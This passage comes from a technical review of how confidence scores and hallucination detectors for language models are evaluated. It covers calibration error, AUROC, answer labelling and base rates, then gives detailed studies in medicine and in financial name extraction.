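| 0.65 or 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE because 90% of the answers are correct, but it is useless for finding errors. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

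The Brier score does separate the useful score from the constant one, but only by 0.01. When all the answers in a bin share one score, it splits into three parts, with $\bar{a}$ as the overall accuracy:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2 \;-\; \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{acc}_m-\bar{a})^2 \;+\; \bar{a}(1-\bar{a}).$$

The last part depends only on how often the model is right, so it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for all three scores. The middle part rewards separating good answers from bad, and is 0.01 for the original and shifted scores and 0 for the constant. The first part penalises miscalibration, and is 0.09 for the shifted score and 0 for the others. The Brier score therefore ranks the constant above the shifted score, although the shifted score finds exactly as many errors as the original.

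For catching hallucinations, AUROC seems more useful than calibration, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful for deployment because it does not show whether the scores are meaningful. A hospital with some labelled answers could discover that answers scored 0.65 are correct 95% of the time and adjust the scores, but no adjustment could make the constant score distinguish one answer from another. Calibration matters more when someone uses the score itself to decide how far to trust an answer.

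### Risk and coverage

A hospital also needs to know how many errors remain after it withholds the low-scoring answers. For a threshold $\tau$, coverage is the share of answers it accepts and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}.$$

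The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold. In the example, risk is 10% at full coverage and 5% at 80% coverage. With the constant score, the hospital could only withhold answers at random, and risk would stay around 10%.

Scores with the same AUROC can have quite different curves. For example, a score might give 44 of the wrong answers 0.10 and all other answers the same high value. Its AUROC would be 0.44 + 0.56/2 = 0.72, the same as before. But the pharmacist would check 44 doses, all of them wrong, instead of 200 to find 60 errors. A hospital with one overworked pharmacist might well prefer this score, even though its AUROC is no higher.

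### Small bins and hidden subgroups

Random variation tends to inflate ECE, especially in small tests. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when its score is 0.90, and a bin holds ten such answers. The measured gap between score and accuracy is zero only if exactly nine are correct, which happens 39% of the time. Although the true gap is zero, the measured gap averages 0.07 with ten answers and less than 0.01 with 1,000. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins never cancel. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the result is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

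Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They generated a million samples of 200 predictions each from a perfectly calibrated model and sorted each sample into 15 equal-width bins. The usual estimate of calibration error was consistently large, even though the true error was zero. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased results than equal-width bins. They worked with image classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for language models, and a specialised test set with a few hundred expert-labelled answers is about the size at which the bias becomes a problem.

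When miscalibration is severe, the choice of bins has little effect on ECE. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3's ECE on exam questions was about 23% in languages other than English, with either 10 or 25 bins, and much lower in English. A single figure for all languages would have hidden this difference. Even an ECE of 0 can hide a badly calibrated subgroup. Suppose 700 of the hospital's 800 answers with a score of 0.95 concern adults and contain 14 errors, while the other 100 concern children and contain 26. ECE is still 0, but only 74% of the doses for children are correct. Calibration also differs between medical specialties, so the groups to check separately are those where an error would do most harm or where training data were probably thin.

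Stated confidence is also harder to test because models use few of the available numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Dai and Wang argue that this makes ECE unreliable because most bins are nearly empty. That may overstate the problem, since nearly empty bins have little weight in ECE, but the test provides very little evidence of how often answers with a rarely used rating, such as 60, are correct.

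Ties also limit how well a score can separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those, compared with 78% overall, so its top rating carried almost no information. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with these figures because they would allow at most about 0.6 if all the questions were pooled. Averaging over three question sets may explain some of the gap.

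### Who decides which answers are correct?

All these measures rely on the labels being correct, which is a reasonable assumption for multiple-choice questions. To label free-text answers, many researchers have used word overlap with a reference answer, most often ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words the two texts share in the same order. A common rule is to count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.3.

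Suppose the reference answer is "50 mg". The reply "According to the referral letter, the patient takes 50 mg each morning" scores 0.29, because ten of its twelve words are not in the reference, and the rule marks it wrong. The reply "500 mg" scores 0.5, because one of its two words matches, and the rule marks it correct even though the dose is ten times too high.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much the choice of labels matters. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer three sets of questions, and labelled the answers once by word overlap with a reference answer (ROUGE-L) and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. For Mistral's answers to questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852 with the overlap labels and 0.584 with the judge's. They report this as a drop of 45.9%, but they divided by the lower figure, and the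 drop from the starting value is 31%. For Llama on the same questions, the AUROC barely changed (0.709 and 0.700), and on TriviaQA it was higher with the judge's labels. Overlap labels therefore don't inflate every result, which makes their effect harder to correct for.

Three human annotators then checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Their agreement was 0.723 with the judge and 0.142 with ROUGE-L. Janiak and colleagues had chosen these answers to include many on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers.

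Answer length explains much of the distortion. Like the raw sequence probability, ROUGE-L falls as an answer gets longer, at least when the reference is short. The raw probability can then seem to predict errors because both partly reflect length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish this from random labelling mistakes, which are unrelated to the score and pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. When mistakes share a cause with the score, they can make a poor method look good, and a larger test set will not correct this.

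Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of labelling answers across four datasets, four models and eight confidence scores, and found that the ranking of the scores changed with the labels. Answer length alone was competitive under most of the word-overlap and text-similarity labels but came last when language models judged correctness. Length can still be a real signal, as it was for one of the models that Agnimo and colleagues tested. A test should therefore report how well length alone performs, to show what the confidence score adds.

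Model judges are better than word overlap, but they also make mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,224 answers to questions about supplied documents, in which up to six people labelled each sentence. A leading commercial model matched the human labels 74.9% of the time, and a single trained annotator was correct only about 77% of the time.

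Chen and colleagues also showed that a detector's score can be inflated when the detector resembles the judge that labels the answers. One of their detectors was, like the judge, a language model. It was given a few examples and instructions to look for hallucinations. They measured it by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations (precision) with the share of hallucinations that the detector flags (recall). Its F1 was 0.929 against the judge's labels but only 0.692 against human labels. The F1 of a detector trained in a different way fell much less, from 0.708 to 0.663.

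Researchers can partly correct for a judge's mistakes if people label a sample of the same answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose a correction of this kind that also gives a margin of error. In its simplest form the reasoning is ordinary algebra. If the judge passes a share $q_1$ of correct answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of wrong ones, and it passes a share $p$ of all answers, then the true accuracy is

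$$\bar{a} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge passes 95% of the hospital's correct doses and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. The measured accuracy would be 87.5%, and the formula recovers the true 90%. Without a correction, the hospital's perfectly calibrated score would appear to have an ECE of 0.035. Applying the formula to each bin would fix this, but only if the judge is equally reliable at every confidence level. A judge that often passes fluent errors could break this assumption, because those errors may also have high confidence scores.

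### Base rates

The base rate is the share of answers in a test set that are hallucinations, and it can vary widely within one study. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors, none of which used token probabilities, on answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three sets, for 600 answers in all. The hallucination rate was 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 74% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and 93% on TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions.

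A rate of 2.5% is surprisingly low for models of this size. Cherif describes judging quality by automatically matching answers to reference answers, so some of the 37-fold difference may come from how the answers were marked.

The study's most impressive result, an AUROC of 0.932 for self-consistency on ARC-Challenge, rests on five hallucinations in 200 answers, as Cherif points out. Three of the four models made no errors there, which left AUROC undefined for 18 of the study's 72 combinations of detector, model and question set. All five errors must therefore have come from the fourth model, SmolLM2. Among SmolLM2's answers, the AUROC of self-consistency was 0.778, so the 0.932 partly reflects a difference between SmolLM2 and the other models.

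When all 600 answers are pooled, self-consistency falls to 0.638, and the best detector, at 0.688, is one in which the model rates its own claims. If each combination of model and question set counts equally, self-consistency comes first. The detectors also rank differently on calibration. Semantic entropy had the lowest ECE of the six, 0.083, but an AUROC of only 0.527. Cherif first had to reverse the semantic entropy scores because they were higher for correct answers than for hallucinations.

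Base rates also make F1 hard to interpret. Cherif chose thresholds on one set of questions and tested them on the others. Thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA reached an average F1 of 0.82 on Natural Questions, 0.85 on TruthfulQA itself and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. A program that flagged every answer as a hallucination would score higher on the first two (0.85 and 0.96) and about the same on the third (0.05). The F1 values therefore mostly reflect how common hallucinations were in each set, rather than how well the thresholds transferred between domains.

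The hospital's score flags 60% of wrong answers and about 16% of correct ones. If these two rates stay the same while the base rate of hallucinations changes, AUROC will remain 0.72.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Accuracy of answers with a score of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9% | 99% |
| 10% | 30% | 95% |
| 74% | 92% | 43% |

At the lowest error rate, a pharmacist would check eleven doses to find one error and might soon stop taking the flags seriously. At the highest, more than half of the answers with a score of 0.95 would be wrong. A calibration result therefore applies only to data with a similar error rate, and researchers often deliberately choose data with many errors. Chen and colleagues, for example, kept questions where a large model's answer shared few words with the reference, and 35% of the answers in their benchmark contain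 hallucinations.

Testing a score on manufactured errors is a shortcut that makes detection look easier than it is. Chen and colleagues trained a detector that reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had written false answers on request, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on hallucinations that arose naturally.

### The same score on different tasks

Most confidence scores became known for their results on short factual questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets that also cover summaries, code, mathematics and tool use, where the model must choose a software tool and write the command for it. Four models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote the answers, and every method was tested on the same answers. The table gives the AUROC of four familiar scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

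| Score | Questions | Supplied documents | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Among the methods that need only text or token probabilities, perplexity ranked first on tool use but sixth of nine on code. Scores also depended on the model. On code from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity fell to 0.54, close to chance, while asking the model whether its answer was true rose to 0.77. Detectors trained on the model's internal activations had higher top scores, up to 0.93 on tool use, but they were not reliably better, and users of closed commercial models cannot run them. Nearly all methods did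 poorly on summaries.

The lowest AUROC values in Li and colleagues' study may be slightly too high. They report more than 500 values by task and model, and none is below 0.50, though detectors that perform at chance should score below 0.50 about as often as above it. Someone may have chosen the direction of each score after seeing the labels, as Cherif did openly for three detectors.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels for all the tasks, including code, where running the programs would have been a more reliable test. Li and colleagues left out answers where the model said it did not know, while Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, so the two studies could report different AUROCs for the same score on the same answers. The differences between tasks in OpenHalDet are more trustworthy than any single value, and large enough that a result on trivia questions is weak evidence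 of how well a score will work on discharge summaries.

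## How reliable are the scores in medicine?

Researchers have tested confidence scores in medicine mostly on examination questions. On these questions, the probability of the answer letter separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, as long as the model has learned the material. The scores are much less reliable on specialist questions, on data from real patients and on diagnoses the model has to write out. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review from September 2026, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

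### Answer letters on licensing questions

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of nine models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination. Each model had to reply in a fixed sentence with the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Every answer had two scores, the stated confidence and the probability of the single token "A", "B", "C", "D" or "E".

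The token probability discriminated better than stated confidence in all nine models. Its AUROC was lowest for GPT-3.5 (0.70) and Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model (0.71), and highest for GPT-4o (0.87). The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o (the study's abstract gives 0.68, but its table and text give 0.70). Llama 3.1 70B had the widest gap, with 0.84 for the token probability and 0.58 for stated confidence.

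GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so it made about 280 errors. The threshold that best separated its right and wrong answers was a token probability that rounds to 100%. Accepting only the answers above it would keep about 1,800 answers, 98% of them correct. About 36 would be wrong, which is 13% of all GPT-4o's errors. Someone who reviewed the other 700 answers would find about 240 errors, or about one in three. This is a good result for a score that takes almost no extra computation, but it is slightly inflated because Bentegeac and colleagues chose each threshold on the same questions they used to evaluate it.

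The scores were much less useful as probabilities. Typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, although accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%. Token probabilities were also too high. GPT-4o had a Brier score of 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with stated confidence, while assigning 0.89 to every answer would also have given a Brier score of about 0.10. Token probabilities were therefore useful almost entirely for ranking the answers.

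Perplexity, calculated over the whole reply, did worse than the probability of the answer letter alone (0.77 against 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B). This is to be expected when the letter is the only informative token and the wording around it is fixed. On licensing questions from mainland China, the AUROC of the token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Bentegeac and colleagues suspect that these small models had seen too little Chinese text.

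These results come from models that date from 2024 or earlier and answered without reasoning first. A current model may write several paragraphs before it answers, and if these conclude that option C is correct, the model will probably give the letter C a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Several leading providers also no longer return log-probabilities, so many developers can use only the model's stated confidence.

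### Stated confidence and medical specialties

In many older models, stated confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 655 questions from five specialties, each in three wordings. For every model, average confidence differed by less than six points between right and wrong answers. GPT-4o averaged 64 when right and 59 when wrong. Qwen2-7B, which had the lowest accuracy, was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

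In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and looked at each specialty separately. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large set of Indian medical examination questions. Six models answered each question and then, when prompted a second time, rated the certainty of their answer from 0 to 100.

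Averaged over specialties, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. GPT-4o had the highest, 0.127. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. A hospital that chose its model by examination score alone could therefore get less reliable confidence scores.

Calibration differed more between specialties than between models. Mean ECE was 0.041 for dermatology and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. The dermatology figure may be little more than noise. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that is right about 90% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance alone if all its scores fell into one bin, and about 0.04 if they were split evenly across three. Chance can hardly explain 0.141, but small differences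 between mid-ranked specialties mean very little.

Social and preventive medicine was also the specialty with the lowest accuracy. If a model's stated confidence stays around 95 in every subject, its ECE will rise wherever its accuracy falls, so the pattern may show only that the models' ratings did not fall in subjects where they were less accurate. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, and they mention that answers in this specialty may be more open to dispute. Whatever the cause, a rating of 95 is a less reliable sign of a correct answer in preventive medicine than in dermatology. The study does not report AUROC, so it cannot show how many errors a hospital would catch by withholding low-scoring answers in either specialty.

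### When a low score triggers a search

Many medical systems can search a collection of documents before they answer. A search takes time and can turn up misleading passages, so some designs search only when the model's confidence is low. This assumes that the model is less confident on the questions it gets wrong.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on three sets of 500 multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-32B first answered without documents. If the margin between its two most probable answer letters was below a threshold, a program retrieved five documents and the model answered again. The 10,000 documents in the collection came from the training portion of MedQA, the licensing question set, so they matched only the MedQA questions. The table gives accuracy without retrieval, accuracy with retrieval for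 every question, and the AUROC of the margin before retrieval.

| Question set | No retrieval | Always retrieve | AUROC of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing questions) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

The margin worked well on the two easier sets, where retrieval made little difference. On the specialist questions, where retrieval helped most, it was no better than chance. The researchers tried every threshold in steps of 0.05 and kept the best one in hindsight, which for the specialist questions meant retrieving every time. They describe the higher AUROCs as good calibration but report no calibration measure.

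Other signals were no better. On 200 of the specialist questions, the three scores based on the first token (highest probability, margin and entropy) and stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 all had AUROCs of about 0.39. Agreement with five further samples had an AUROC of 0.522. Using any of the token scores to decide when to search gave 17.5% accuracy, compared with 19.4% for searching at random and 27.0% for always searching.

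She and colleagues conclude from the values near 0.39 that higher confidence went with wrong answers. The evidence for this is weak, because chance can easily move an AUROC by 0.1 in a sample of 200 questions with about 30 correct answers. The margin's AUROC on specialist questions is 0.391 in this table, 0.506 in the one based on 500 questions and 0.45 in another that gives no sample size. The result from the largest sample is the most reliable, and it suggests that the margin was uninformative rather than misleading.

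Guessing probably explains part of this collapse. With ten options per question, a model that could answer about 5% of the questions correctly without guessing, and guessed the rest, would be right 14.8% of the time. Nearly two thirds of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. No score can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even a score that identified every answer that wasn't a guess would have an AUROC of only about 0.68, still well above the observed 0.506.

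The attempts to repair the margin are weaker evidence than they seem, because three of the five reported strategies could not have produced a useful improvement. One is the uncorrected margin. Two others could only preserve the order of the scores, which leaves AUROC at 0.506, or reverse it, which gives 0.494. The remaining two also took into account how closely each question resembled the licensing questions, and reached 0.503 and 0.507.

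The test of five larger models is more informative, because these models had learned more of the material and lucky guesses affected the results less. Each model answered 200 questions per set and stated its confidence. AUROC was lower on the specialist questions than on the licensing questions for three models, falling from 0.869 to 0.614 for Qwen3.7-Plus, from 0.842 to 0.538 for GLM-5.1 and from 0.815 to 0.532 for MiniMax-M2.5. For the other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, stated confidence was already near chance on the licensing questions, though they made only 8 and 18 errors there. The drop is therefore clear in only three of the five models, but none of the five had a dependable score on specialist questions. It is unknown whether their token probabilities would have been more reliable.

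She and colleagues recommend always retrieving documents when nobody has tested the confidence score on the kind of question being asked. Their figures support this, since constant retrieval lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points at worst and raised it by 11.2 at best. (The gain may be slightly smaller, because they also report that retrieval corrected 66 specialist answers and spoiled 13, a net gain of 10.6 points.) But even with the retrieved documents, the main model still got three out of four specialist questions wrong. A clinic would need to know which answers to trust after retrieval, and She and colleagues measured confidence only before it.

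### Current models on diagnostic cases

The strongest recent models give some reason to think that scores can stay reliable on harder material. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) used 172 questions from Spanish specialty examinations and 70 diagnostic cases. Most of the cases were published reports of rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them. Each case came with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, which included the correct one in 52 cases.

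GPT-6 Sol stated a probability for each option. The study's other main models are built for choosing among fixed answers and return a probability for each option without writing any text. They include Jev, Microsoft-Decision-1 and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI offers in this form. For the English version of the examination, the table shows what happens if a clinic accepts only answers with a probability of at least 0.90.

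| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam answers accepted (correct) | Case accuracy | Cases accepted (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.4% | 170 (170) | 76.9% | 23 (23) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.7% | 127 (127) | 63.5% | 22 (21) |
| Jev | 91.9% | 132 (130) | 50.0% | 13 (11) |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 86.0% | 138 (132) | 40.4% | 15 (11) |

GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities worked as confidence scores should. On the cases, the model was right less often than on the examination and gave fewer high scores. All 23 of its high-scoring answers on the cases were correct, though with so few answers the true accuracy above the threshold could still be as low as about 86%. Testing Jev's scores only on the examination would have been misleading, even though both tests came from the same specialty. Its ECE was 0.010 on the examination but 0.174 on the cases, where two of its 13 high-scoring diagnoses were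 wrong.

The 18 cases with no correct option show a weakness that ordinary examinations cannot, because examinations always offer the right answer. Six of the nine model set-ups gave at least one of their wrong choices in these cases a probability of 0.90 or more. When Madrid-García and colleagues added "None of the above" to every list, GPT-6 Luna chose it in four of the 18 cases and GPT-6 Sol never did. Spreading probability over a list of options assumes that the answer is on the list, which a doctor with a new patient cannot be sure of.

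The scores seem even less reliable on images. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 94 quiz cases with ultrasound and other images and very little clinical text. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.176 when it stated its confidence once, compared with 0.063 on Boie and colleagues' written questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.340, compared with 0.060 on the written questions. Claude's accuracy was 49% on the images and 89% on the written questions, and its confidence evidently fell much less. The two studies used different prompts and the image set is small, but it is hard to attribute a gap this large to either.

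Agreement across 20 repeated answers ranked the image cases better than a single stated confidence did for Gemini 3 Pro (AUROC 0.790 against 0.532), about equally well for GPT-5 (0.740 and 0.719) and slightly worse for Claude (0.668 and 0.706). Han and colleagues also multiplied the share of runs that gave a particular answer by the average confidence stated for that answer. This combined score reached an AUROC of 0.826 for Gemini and 0.767 for GPT-5, but they devised it on the same 94 cases, so it needs testing on new ones. Twenty runs of GPT-5 took nearly half an hour per case, but ten seemed to be enough.

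These cases were still multiple choice, because Han and colleagues had excluded 236 others without answer options. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports a test in which older models judged whether children's wrist radiographs showed a broken bone. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence was 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong.

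### Patients instead of questions

Before ordering tests, a doctor estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease. This estimate is called the pre-test probability. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's token probability can be read as a pre-test probability and found that it can't.

One study used the records of 660 hospital patients. Physicians had reviewed the charts to establish who had sepsis (43%), an abnormal heart rhythm (16%) or heart failure (11%). A program turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory values into a sentence, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B answered whether the patient had each disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. The AUROC, which is the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher probability than one without it, averaged 0.499 for the token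 probability and 0.509 when the models stated a percentage.

The token probabilities all lay between 0.323 and 0.337, whoever the patient was. This made calibration look misleadingly good for sepsis, where the ECE was 0.07 with both models, lower than the 0.09 of a conventional statistical classifier trained on the same measurements, because a constant of about 0.33 is not far from 43%. For heart failure, where the same constant is three times too high, the ECE was 0.21 for Mistral and 0.25 for Llama.

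The models' internal activations did contain useful information about the patients. A classifier that Gao and colleagues trained on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.71 for sepsis, close to that of the classifier trained on the raw measurements. The probability of "A" did not reflect this information. Both models are now old, and a list of 25 clinical values is an awkward input for a language model, so newer systems may do better. The study is still a reason for caution about examination results, because someone has already picked out the telling details for a licensing question, unlike for a hospital record.

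### Diagnoses and reports in free text

An examination answer is one letter with one probability to read, but a written diagnosis spans several tokens. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which its tokeniser splits into five pieces. The model's uncertainty was very high at the first piece, "Ant", but the rest were almost certain to follow, so the average token probability was still 0.754. Long technical names therefore hide uncertainty in much the same way as the brackets and field names around a dose.

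Ren and colleagues compared 27 scores on models' open-ended diagnoses, using licensing questions with the answer options removed, real doctor–patient conversations and synthetic ones. With Llama 3.1, a score based on token entropy had an AUROC of 0.766 on the licensing questions and 0.501 on the synthetic conversations. Stated confidence did comparatively well on both kinds of conversation but poorly on the licensing questions. Choosing a score by its results on the licensing questions would therefore have led to the wrong choice for consultations.

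They also revealed each case in stages, from a single sentence to the full description, and accuracy rose steadily as the models received more information. Examination questions avoid the problem of missing information by supplying every necessary fact. Suppose a patient reports stomach pain and fever, and the model suggests food poisoning. Even if that is right, the same symptoms fit appendicitis, and a doctor would ask more questions before settling on either. A score that tracks only whether the answer is correct would ideally be high if the diagnosis is right, but a cautious clinician would want it to be low. Ren and colleagues propose a score that compares what the patient has said with a retrieved list of expected symptoms and counts what is missing or contradictory. On the synthetic conversations, its AUROC with Llama 3.1 was 0.129 above the average of the 27 existing scores.

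The most encouraging result on written diagnoses is in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026). Their system questions a simulated patient, looks up examination and test results from a real hospital record, and writes a diagnosis with its reasoning. On 551 cases, a score based on the diagnosis's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.747, and one based on agreement across five complete runs had an AUROC of 0.860. Some wrong diagnoses had high token probabilities but changed from one run to the next.

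Requiring an agreement of at least 0.90 kept 49.4% of cases, and 98.9% of those were correct. The system would handle about 272 patients alone and get three wrong. Doctors would review the other 279 and find 49 wrong diagnoses and 230 correct ones. This would be a real help, but every patient in the test had one of seven conditions, while a ward admits people with hundreds of different conditions. The labels were also imperfect. In one case the system repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, in line with the radiology report. The test counted this as an error because the coding system had no code for the condition and the record listed diverticulitis instead.

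Free text also makes thresholds sensitive to the prompt. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, models read descriptions of epileptic seizures and estimated where in the brain the seizures began. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised average confidence by about 14%, and adding reasoning written by an epilepsy specialist raised it by 21%. If a hospital improves its prompt but keeps its old threshold, more answers may pass, including wrong ones.

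A discharge summary makes dozens of claims. *Reverse Probing* (2026) points out that most methods give one score to the whole case, which does not help a reader find a wrong sentence. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models answered questions about radiology reports and rated their own answers. The ratings barely correlated with accuracy (at most 0.124), and Grok rated 69% of its answers 10 out of 10. One answer mentioned a rib fracture that the report did not confirm, apparently because the patient's age and history made one likely. Another left out a new blood clot in a vein. Token probabilities might in principle have flagged the fracture, but not the clot, because the answer contained no tokens about it.

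## How reliable are the scores in finance, law and code?

Outside medicine, researchers have tested confidence scores on names extracted from company filings, on the choice of legal precedents and on generated code. Most scores rank right answers above wrong ones better than chance, but a score that does well on one kind of document or programming language often does poorly on another. What counts as a correct answer also differs among the three fields, which affects how reliable a score appears.

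### Names in company filings

Banks use software to pull the names of people, companies and places out of documents, for example to check them against a sanctions list. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models for this task and tested them on different kinds of text. They further trained the main model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on about 1,000 sentences from agreements that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For each sentence, the model listed the names in a fixed format and labelled each one as a person, an organisation or a location. The test sets were 299 more sentences from filings, 300 from financial news and 300 tweets on general topics. The model produced the errors itself, unlike in the ECLIPSE test, where Singha wrote the false answers.

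The table gives the AUROC of four scores, with the expected calibration error (ECE) in brackets, averaged over three training runs.

| Score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.839 (0.512) | 0.661 (0.593) | 0.626 (0.586) |
| Span probability of the name | 0.801 (0.362) | 0.690 (0.407) | 0.721 (0.370) |
| Probability of the label | 0.492 (0.506) | 0.536 (0.533) | 0.511 (0.573) |
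| Self-consistency (five samples) | 0.690 (0.116) | 0.671 (0.120) | 0.682 (0.100) |

Sequence probability was the best score on filings, but its margin over chance fell by more than half on news and tweets. Span probability's margin fell less, but the difference is clear only on tweets, because on news it is no larger than the variation between training runs.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to formatting. Most of the output is formatting tokens, which have a probability near 1 whatever the sentence is about, so the sequence probability on tweets stayed at around 0.9 even when the name was wrong. The same dilution hid the doubtful dose in the hospital's database entry.

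Dilution explains the high ECE well but the fall in AUROC less convincingly. A fixed block of near-certain tokens raises every score without changing their order, and the output had the same format on filings, where sequence probability ranked names best. Another cause probably contributes on tweets. Sequence probability gives all the names in a sentence the same score, so it cannot rank a right name above a wrong one beside it. The tweets contain about two names each, while the filings average one per sentence.

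The ordering looks less settled with a larger model of 1.5 billion parameters. On filings, span probability scored 0.819 and sequence probability 0.764, while on tweets the two were almost equal (0.638 and 0.637). This was a single training run, so small differences mean little. Span probability still looks like the safer choice for extraction, because it was clearly behind in only one of these six comparisons.

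Self-consistency had by far the lowest ECE, but on news and tweets, accuracy fell among the names with the highest agreement, where it should have been highest. Zheng and colleagues examined the errors and found that the model repeatedly mistook prominent capitalised words for people or organisations in all five samples. A bank that accepted only unanimous names would have let these errors through, and the low overall ECE would not have revealed the problem.

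### Withholding the doubtful sentences

The study's most striking result is on abstention, where the system withholds its lowest-scoring answers. The model's list of names for a sentence counted as wrong if it had any error, including a missing name. On filings, 34.3% of all lists were wrong, but fewer than 2% were wrong among the 40% of sentences with the highest span probability. That 40% was about 120 sentences, so at most two lists were wrong.

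Much of this gain probably comes from sentences with no names in them. The model found only about a third of the names in the filings, yet two thirds of its lists were correct. For both figures to hold, at least 90 or so of the 299 sentences must have contained no names, and the model must have correctly returned an empty list for them. An empty list has no span, so Zheng and colleagues scored it by its sequence probability. That score was probably close to 1 because an empty list is all formatting, so the empty lists would have ranked near the top.

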